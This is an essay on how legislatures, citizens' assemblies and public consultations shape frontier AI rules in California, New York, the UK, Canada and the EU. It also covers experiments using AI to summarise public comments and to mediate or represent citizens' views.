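At a policy committee hearing, a few selected witnesses on each side get a few minutes to speak. Other people usually give only their name, organisation and position on the proposal. A voter can register an opinion this way but has little chance to explain it.

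According to slides by AI Among Humans, a reading group that studied California's audit bills, "most bills die" just before the full chamber votes, many of them silently. The group also calls the governor's stage "very predictable", which does not fit well with what happened to SB 1047. Citizens can bypass the legislature with a ballot initiative, but that requires more than half a million valid signatures, and campaigns generally pay people to collect them.

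### California's four bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three non-profit organisations sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action, and Encode Justice, a group led by young people. The bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

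The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with venture capital firms, CalChamber and several Californian Democrats in Congress. In August 2024 the Assembly's fiscal committee made large cuts. It dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and restricted the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a letter the month before. Anyone can compare the letter with the amended text, so this is some of the clearest evidence that an outside party, in this case a developer, influenced a frontier AI bill.

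Both chambers passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. Others could examine and dispute those reasons, so the veto meets the test of public reasons better than the negotiations that preceded it. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the California legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

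Newsom instead asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, to lead a working group on frontier models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company, so the group's independence was open to question. The group published a draft in March 2025, accepted written comments from anyone for three weeks, and finished in June. Three weeks was enough time for a policy organisation to respond to a long technical draft, but residents could comment only if they knew the draft existed. The final report favoured public disclosure of safety practices, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

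Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which at first kept only the whistleblower protections and public computing cluster from SB 1047. In July 2025, after the experts had reported, he added safety frameworks, incident reports and, from 2030, independent audits. Encode and an affiliate of Economic Security Project Action again sponsored the bill, this time with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it, while CalChamber and other trade groups opposed it. Legislators removed the audits before the final vote. The law Newsom signed kept the whistleblower protections, as Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*.

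Audits came back in weaker form in 2026. Two legislators had introduced audit bills on the same day in February 2025. California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025) lists Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as its author and Wiener as coauthor. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the other bill, SB 813, which the non-profit Fathom sponsored. According to FastDemocracy's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, SB 813 passed a Senate committee 5 to 2 and the full Senate 31 to 7 in January 2026.

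SB 813 was more ambitious at that stage. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for checking legal compliance and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they did more than the law required. The bill that Newsom signed on 9 September drops the commission and keeps a voluntary scheme. In a California State Senate press release, McNerney credits the idea of independent evaluation to the governor's expert panel. AB 1405, which created the register of auditors, also set standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reported.

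The four bills treated outside checking differently. SB 1047 required it every year. The July draft of SB 53 postponed the requirement until 2030, and the signed version dropped it. The next bill made outside checking a service that developers may choose to buy. Civil society groups got the subject onto the agenda and kept it there for three years, but they did not secure the requirement.

### New York and Illinois

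New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its main authors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. An industry-backed super PAC spent heavily against Bores when he later ran for Congress. Unlike SB 53, the bill forbade developers to release a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

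Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. New York governors often agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and the two sides negotiate those changes in private. Trade associations and investors lobbied her for a less strict law, while more than 150 parents wrote asking her to sign the bill unchanged.

She signed in December 2025, after legislators had accepted amendments that brought the act close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the largest fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a few stricter features. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The parents' letter is documented public input on a formal rule, but the legislators did the opposite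 of what it asked. The changes might have gone further without the letter, but nobody outside the negotiations can check.

Illinois's law, SB 315, resembles the other two but also requires the annual independent audits that California legislators had removed from SB 53. A provision that fails in one state can therefore pass in another, so campaigners have more than one chance to get it adopted and companies have several bills to fight.

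### When a law only agrees with the polls

Most voters want AI regulated, as supporters of these laws often point out, but a law can match public opinion without being influenced by it. Suppose that 70% of voters want incident reports and 70% want audits. Developers accept the reports but fight the audits, and the legislature requires only the reports. That requirement is acceptable to both voters and developers, and only the omission of audits shows that developers had more influence.

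Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with surveys of what people at different incomes wanted. After controlling for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interests, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied that middle-income and affluent majorities had agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that where they disagreed, the affluent had got their way only 53% of the time. The size of the inequality remains in dispute, but both papers support looking at cases where the public and the powerful want different things.

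SB 53 offers few such cases. Legislators kept duties that the major developers were already more or less meeting voluntarily, and dropped the duty that would have let outsiders check the developers' work. Polls on particular bills aren't much help either. In 2024, groups on both sides of SB 1047 published surveys in which voters appeared to agree with them, but each side had described the bill in its own terms.

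The bills' drafts and the letters about them are better evidence. They show that California legislators have taken up some of what organised civil society wanted, since its groups sponsored SB 53 and the whistleblower protections had been in their earlier bill. The working group's recommendations then shaped what Wiener added. The record of these bills also includes letters and phone calls from residents without an organisation behind them, but no one has traced a clause to those residents.

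### The fight over which legislature decides

This effort in state capitols could lose its value if Congress overrides the resulting laws through preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state law on the same subject. The technology industry has pursued preemption since 2025.

Senator Ted Cruz added a clause to that year's budget bill that would have withheld funds from states that enforced AI laws over a ten-year period. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the margin overstates the opposition. A second attempt failed that December. By March 2026, Republican leaders were trying to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's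 online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

President Trump has also tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found in May that the task force existed but that much of the remaining work had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of state laws. In March, the White House published a framework for legislation saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026). That wording would cover most of SB 53. But the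 framework is only a request to Congress, and WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

The most serious proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page first draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI and, in exchange, required the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The freeze and the developers' new duties would have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

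They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

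Companies can also take part in drafting bills. Anthropic has given members of Congress its own complete bill, which would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one national standard because conflicting state laws cost companies money and burden small businesses most. His argument is reasonable for rules on age checks or chatbots but weak for frontier AI laws, whose heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, replied that states can test different approaches. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to the proposed freeze because "three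 years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Whether state legislators are easier to reach than members of Congress depends on the state. A member of Utah's state house represents about 45,000 people, while a member of the US House from Utah represents more than 800,000. A California state senator represents nearly a million, which is more than a typical member of the US House. For Californians, the value of a state law lies more in having a second legislature to try when Congress does nothing than in having legislators who are easier to reach.

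As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) summarises the attempts so far: an executive order, a framework and a draft policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So neither party can pass its version of preemption alone, and the state laws will probably stand for some time.

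### Two committees and a late reply in London

Britain has no law on frontier AI. The government controls most of Parliament's timetable, and a private member's bill, which a legislator introduces without the government's backing, seldom passes. One on "artificial superintelligence" was before Parliament this autumn, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. People outside Parliament more often contribute through a select committee, which investigates a subject, takes evidence from anyone who writes in, and publishes recommendations that ministers are expected to answer within two months.

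The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each house, opened an inquiry into human rights and the regulation of AI in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The campaign group Privacy International submitted written evidence and was then invited to testify, which it lists among its results in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It appeared in October 2025 alongside Amnesty International UK, Big Brother Watch and Glitch. The committee also held hearings with Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its list of the kinds of people it heard from includes academics, campaigners, regulators and entrepreneurs, but no residents chosen by lot.

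On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It noted that regulators had no power to test systems before release or to stop a dangerous one (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and redress, but two proposals directly concern frontier AI. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which now depends on developers' cooperation. Parliament would also prohibit the development of systems that might evade human control, with the details to be settled after a public consultation (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

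The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November. On 17 November, rights groups wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to complain that it had not replied. Leaders of three of the four groups that had testified together signed the letter, later published as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The government answered on 20 November. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the institute. It said that it would keep the present framework under review and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. The committee received an answer that gave some reasons, which is more than the citizens' panels on AI received, but the law did not change.

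A possible exception appeared in October. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government had added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever they are based. The clause overlaps with the committee's complaint about testing, made a month earlier. It does not count as uptake, because ministers did not present it as a response and the summer's security incidents could explain it equally well.

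Two days before the government's reply, a House of Commons committee had also asked for legislation. Its members want a regulator that can pause dangerous training and block releases. They think ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Deciding that level of risk is the task that seemed to suit a citizens' assembly best. In Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI*, Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos argues that any British AI law should include a "deliberative platform" for ordinary people.

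Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before a British bill. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. His office's statement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), quotes him as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". An agreement between governments could fairly be described that way, but British voters would have fewer ways to influence it than a bill, because they cannot send evidence to a G20 negotiation or ask their MP to amend its text.

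### Parliaments that share the work with an assembly

Some parliaments have gone beyond hearings and included citizens chosen by lot in their own procedures. The most complete arrangement is in German-speaking East Belgium, which has about 80,000 people. Members of its standing council serve for 18 months. They can take subjects from parliamentary groups, the government, or any proposal with 100 signatures, then convene an assembly of 25 to 50 residents. After the assembly reports, a parliamentary committee discusses each recommendation in public with the minister responsible and some of the citizens, and publishes its reply. The committee later meets the citizens again to review what has happened.

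This arrangement is very good at keeping politicians answerable, because they have to come back and explain themselves. It is harder to say how much difference the assemblies have made, because ministers usually already had plans for the early subjects, which included nursing care, inclusive schooling and housing. The early assemblies did not cover frontier AI. The community runs its own schools and could decide how teachers use AI, but it has no power to regulate model developers.

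Since 2021, the Brussels regional parliament has been able to form deliberative committees of 15 elected members and 45 residents drawn by lot, and 1,000 residents can petition for a subject. The members and residents discuss the subject together. The residents then vote in secret, and their vote is advisory. The elected members vote openly afterward, and those who go against the residents' majority must explain why. Some months later, a permanent committee of the parliament reports on what has happened to the proposals.

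The first of these committees made 43 recommendations on 5G mobile networks, a technical subject with strong commercial interests behind it. The region afterwards loosened its radiation limits so that operators could build the networks. But the regional government had already agreed to this with the operators in 2018, so residents could at most affect the conditions attached to the decision. Later committees took up homelessness, biodiversity and other subjects, but none is known to have considered frontier AI.

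Politicians who deliberate alongside citizens may dominate the discussion because they are practised speakers. Ireland held a constitutional convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians that began in 2012, and Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) found little sign that the politicians had dominated. Politicians who have heard the evidence may also defend the result to their colleagues later. The convention's recommendation on same-sex marriage led to the 2015 referendum, in which 62% voted in favour.

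Ireland considered abortion in separate stages. An assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, met over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended much wider access than most politicians had expected. In the autumn of 2017, a committee of both houses of parliament took its own evidence, accepted most of the assembly's proposals and dropped some of the grounds on which the assembly would have allowed abortion. The government published an outline of the law it would pass if voters agreed to change the constitution, and in May 2018 66.4% voted for the change. The committee gave elected politicians responsibility for the detail, and the referendum let voters decide on the constitutional change themselves instead of deferring to the assembly.

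An assembly's proposal can still fail to reach the ballot. A later assembly on gender equality asked for new constitutional wording on family and care, and a parliamentary committee drafted some. The government chose weaker wording on care, and in March 2024 voters rejected both the family and care amendments by more than two to one. No Irish citizens' assembly has taken up frontier AI; their subjects have included climate change and drug use.

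Most frontier AI rules need revising too often to suit the Irish sequence. The British committee's proposed ban on developing systems that may evade human control suits it better, because people can say yes or no to the principle and leave the definition to legislators. An assembly could consider the principle first, and a parliamentary committee could then examine the assembly's reasons before ministers drafted a bill.

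## Written consultations and the use of AI to summarise public input

Sending a written comment takes a citizen far less time than joining an assembly, and thousands of people can do it at once, but somebody then has to read the comments.

### From notice to decision

A consultation opens with a notice containing a draft rule or a list of questions, and the comment period often lasts one or two months. Officials then sort the replies by topic and type of sender and summarise them, increasingly with software, before the authority decides. The authority may repeat the cycle with a new draft, as the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice did.

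An authority's obligations to the people who replied depend on what it is making. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to issue a binding regulation must generally publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must also respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a point that, if true, would be a reason to change the rule. An objection that the agency's cost estimate leaves out the price of computing would probably qualify, but simply saying "I hate this rule" would not. If the agency ignores a significant point, people harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

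An agency that issues a request for information has no duty to answer the comments it receives. It is collecting ideas, usually before it has proposed a regulation and sometimes without planning one.

Even the stricter duty only requires an agency to explain itself. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies referred to a comment, they had not changed the binding text. They often discussed comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. The procedure is therefore better at getting agencies to respond to comments than at getting them to change rules because of them.

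Tran and colleagues studied 40 federal consultations on AI, which drew 13,698 comments. They set aside 10,452 short ones, about 80% of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that comments of less than two pages seldom contain much substance. Further exclusions left 2,664. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. But the study did not measure whom the agencies listened to, and companies can also make their case in meetings.

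### Ten thousand replies to the White House

In February 2025, the White House science office issued a request for information asking the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

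*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, found that about 93% of the responses came from individuals, and that about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. Many of these people worried about AI's effect on artists. Organisations sent 721 submissions, from which IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations. Frontier developers as a group concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

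The developers wanted different things. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) report in *The People Have Spoken* that OpenAI asked for federal law to override state rules and that Meta opposed export controls on open model weights (the files that let anyone run a model). Anthropic wanted developers to be required to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. Civil rights groups asked for enforceable bias audits and ways to get redress.

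Both research teams used AI to read the responses, but they reached different conclusions about how many had substance. IFP described more than 90% of individuals' submissions as extremely short, non-substantive and negative. Carvão and colleagues told Google's Gemini model to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it removed 485, fewer than 5% of the total. The teams probably defined substance differently. A one-line demand that AI companies pay artists, for example, proposes a policy without arguing for it. Officials who want to know what people care about would need to keep such responses, since selecting only developed proposals would discard most of what the public said.

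Carvão and colleagues had first compared Gemini's labels with those of an OpenAI model. The two models agreed on about 99% of labels for the type of sender and about 85% for the sender's general outlook on AI. This suggests the labelling is fairly consistent, though two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares it with comments from about 755 organisations. The plan included several of their common requests, such as training for workers, more energy for data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, which were also among their most common requests. It told federal agencies to consider limiting some funding to states with burdensome AI laws, which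 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. The plan also gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned.

Copyright, which nearly all the individual commenters wrote about, does not appear in the plan. President Trump argued in his launch speech against enforcing it so strictly that it held back innovation. Commenters at least learned his view, but nobody explained why the plan left the subject out.

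The overlap between the plan and industry's requests is weak evidence of industry influence, because the president had already promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI in the January executive order that commissioned the plan. The plan gave a testing centre in the Commerce Department the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. That is close to part of what Anthropic requested, but the plan did not make testing compulsory and has no force of law.

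Other consultations have drawn far fewer comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three of them. A 2024 US request about open-weight models drew 326 comments, about one for every million residents. Australia received 510 on its discussion paper, and Colombia received 73 on its plan for ethical AI, more than half of them from academics. None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. The Action Plan drew about 30 times as many comments as the earlier US request, but the people who commented did not get a fuller reply.

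### Canada hands the sorting to AI

Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public 26 questions in October 2025 to help prepare a national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers. About 83% of participants replied as individuals and 17% for an organisation. Participants were self-selected, and the few personal details they gave show that they were not representative of the population. Of the 3,132 who stated where their organisation was, 7.6% named Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

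The ministry allowed 30 days for its consultation on Canada's AI strategy. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The government had also appointed a task force of experts whose reports came out only in February 2026, but it gave the public no extra time. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for a longer consultation, a more balanced task force and a rewritten survey, according to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. Some of them then organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI".

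ISED analysed the answers with survey software and four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models sorted answers by theme and sentiment, and staff checked and refined the results. ISED called the reporting "thorough, unbiased" and months faster than traditional methods. All four companies had a stake in the strategy. Nothing suggests that the models' output favoured them, but ISED could have addressed that concern by publishing its instructions to the models.

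The resulting summary lists calls for tax credits, public funding and government contracts for Canadian AI companies alongside calls for independent audits, strict liability and penalties for breaking AI rules. The ministry attributed nearly all of them to "respondents", so a reader can't tell which came from companies and which from individuals, or how many people supported each one.

*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, fills part of that gap using the data file that ISED published. BetaKit found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Ethical harms came up in 32% and productivity in only 21%, although the ministry had featured productivity prominently. Keyword counts are crude, because a complaint that privacy rules are strangling Canadian business is counted under harm for using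 the word "privacy". But anyone can repeat the count, whereas the minister's office did not explain its weighting of the answers when BetaKit asked.

ISED said that its system put at least 90% of responses in the right category, but did not say how it measured this. Even if the figure is correct, it allows for up to about 6,460 errors among 64,600 answers. If 1% of the answers, or 646, raised an unusual worry, the system could misfile every one of them and still score 99% overall. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to lose uncommon views like these and to make people sound more united than they were. He proposes showing participants how the software categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes. Canada's experts might have used such a right too, since Geist (2026), a law professor, found that their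 disagreements about how far and how fast to regulate AI largely disappeared from the government's summary.

Canada published its strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) reports that the government promised free AI training for everyone and set a target for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034. Respondents had asked for training. But the ministry's questions included how to speed up AI adoption and support new skills, so it would have received ideas on both regardless of what the public thought of the goal. The answers fitted the government's agenda well, but the strategy gives little evidence that they changed it.

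### Nine thousand copies

Suppose a Model Safety Office proposes that developers give 60 days' notice before releasing a frontier model, and receives 10,000 comments. 9,000 people sent in a campaign group's template supporting the proposal. The other 1,000 wrote their own comments, 300 in favour and 700 against.

An official who counts every comment will report 93% support, but counting each distinct text once gives 30%, because only 301 of the 1,001 texts are in favour. Neither figure measures public opinion, because the commenters chose whether to write. If the campaign group emailed three million members, only 0.3% of them replied, and nobody knows what the rest think.

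Now suppose that one of the 700 opponents runs a hospital's computer systems and asks for an exemption for urgent security fixes, the option the office overlooked in the earlier example. Her comment is one in 10,000 by the first method and one in 1,001 by the second, yet it is the comment most likely to improve the rule. A sensible official would group the 9,000 copies, answer their argument once, and record how many people cared enough to send it. The official would then look for points that only one person had made.

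The record of a consultation is unreliable if the senders are invented. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many of them using real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student had sent 7.7 million opposing repeal, using made-up names.

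Much of the net neutrality fraud relied on repeated text, which software can detect. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, avoided repetition by having a language model write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal website and told the officials, who removed them. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Language models have improved greatly since, so an agency that wants to know how many people hold a view now has to check identities, which may deter people who have reason to stay anonymous.

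### A machine that drafts common ground

Even a perfect summary of genuine comments is not deliberation, because the commenters have not heard or answered one another. Several groups have tried to add that exchange without hiring a facilitator for every table. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial on social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question online, and 41 of them, chosen by lot, then discussed it in three sessions. For part of the time, the software only nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% felt they had a chance to contribute, but there were awkward silences, and some quieter members hardly spoke.

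The best-known experiment gives AI a larger role. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which mediates among people who never talk to each other directly.

Each person in a group of about five first writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines those predictions to choose which drafts the members see. The members rate these drafts and write criticisms of the leading one. The system then produces revised statements, and the members choose among them.

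The voting rule compares drafts in pairs, so a draft that three of five members rank first will win however much the other two dislike it. Writing criticisms gives those two another chance to change the text. The researchers found that successful statements kept to the majority's position while including dissenting views.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research. Group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and they rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. But the human mediators were other participants paid to do the job well, so the result does not show that the machine can outperform a professional. Agreement among participants rose by about eight percentage points on average after they took part. A later study of 200 people recruited to resemble the British population produced similar results.

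These results came from real people judging statements about their own opinions. That is a good test of whether a text expresses common ground, but a weaker test of deliberation, because the machine doesn't check facts and people never have to answer a hard question from someone who disagrees with them. An agency could use the machine to find wording that most commenters accept, but the commenters might all share the same mistake about how frontier models work.

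### Agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine still requires each person to write and rate. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, tried to reduce that burden in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person about a question of AI policy, then argues on that person's behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. Another AI model writes the policy and revises it during the discussion.

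The researchers began with personas, invented people whom a language model describes in detail. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the personas were satisfied so easily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. They therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task that forced a conflict.

Each persona's influence was measured by how close the final budget came to what it wanted. If a persona wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the gaps are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity score is 80 out of 100. In 5,947 discussions, a persona gained influence by telling its agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also did better. A system like this would fail the equal voice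 test unless its designers limited such advantages, because a citizen could gain influence through clever instructions or a better model.

Only the last experiment involved real people. The researchers recruited 746 Americans and had each of them try three ways of setting a budget: speaking in a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to an AI model that decided alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when the model decided alone.

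According to Anthis and colleagues, sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the results of a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, agents closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or just over half. More importantly, even the people who spoke for themselves were speaking to machines, so the experiment did not test whether agents reach the decision a group of humans would have reached together. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that it had been "steamrolled".

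### Consent and accountability

Some researchers simulate the public instead of consulting real people. Das and colleagues built 3,200 simulated Canadians from the records of an international survey of adult skills and had them rate 20 policies from *AI for All*. For support, 99.5% of ratings were in the upper half of the scale, but ratings of whether the policies would work or help the simulated citizens personally were far less favourable. Among those modelled on adults who had never used a digital device, only 12.3% of ratings indicated an expected personal benefit.

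That last result is a warning about whom a training programme might miss. The 99.5% is a reason to be cautious about simulated citizens. Such near-unanimity is hard to believe when the real Canadians who answered the consultation were sharply divided about AI, even though the two groups answered different questions and the real respondents chose to take part. Simulations can do better when they start from more information. Das and colleagues cite agents built from interviews with 1,052 people, which reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the agents would get 68% right.

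The main problem for democracy is that predicting people's views, however accurately, does not give them the chance to question the rules they live under, which deliberative democrats want them to have. The people in the skills survey never agreed to have their profiles used to simulate opinions on national policy, and most will never know. A simulated citizen also cannot vote against a minister who ignores it or take an official to court.

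Neither research team answers this objection directly, but both limit their claims. Das and colleagues say their ratings are not estimates of public opinion and that such simulations should not replace consultation. Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise a chapter whose authors likewise want AI to assist citizens' judgment.

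The reply works for simulations that officials use to find problems before they consult anyone, as they might test a questionnaire. It also partly works for an agent that speaks for a real person. If the organisers let her, she can agree to the interview, read what the agent said for her and complain if it was wrong. She may still lose something by not taking part herself. In the experiment, people's own budgets changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 when they took part themselves.

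But Anthis and colleagues also suggest using agents where the policy depends on private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. This is appealing for frontier AI, where the details of a dangerous capability may have to stay secret. The citizen would then have to accept a decision made partly on her behalf without being able to read the evidence or, perhaps, her own agent's argument. Although she had officially taken part, she would be deferring as blindly as Lafont feared.

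## Civil society in the drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI

Rights groups, writers' associations, academics and companies spent ten months commenting on successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They could compare each new draft with what they had asked for and try again, whereas most people who answer a consultation reply only once. Developers could also discuss the drafts with the people writing them, in workshops closed to the other participants.

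### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models only late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. They kept those rules broad. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It does not specify which dangers to test for or how good a test must be.

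Engineers would normally settle such questions in technical standards, but these take years to write. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply in the meantime. Officials can also revise a code more easily than legislators can amend a law. Critics of the industry add that companies lobbied in 2023 to have binding duties moved out of the Act.

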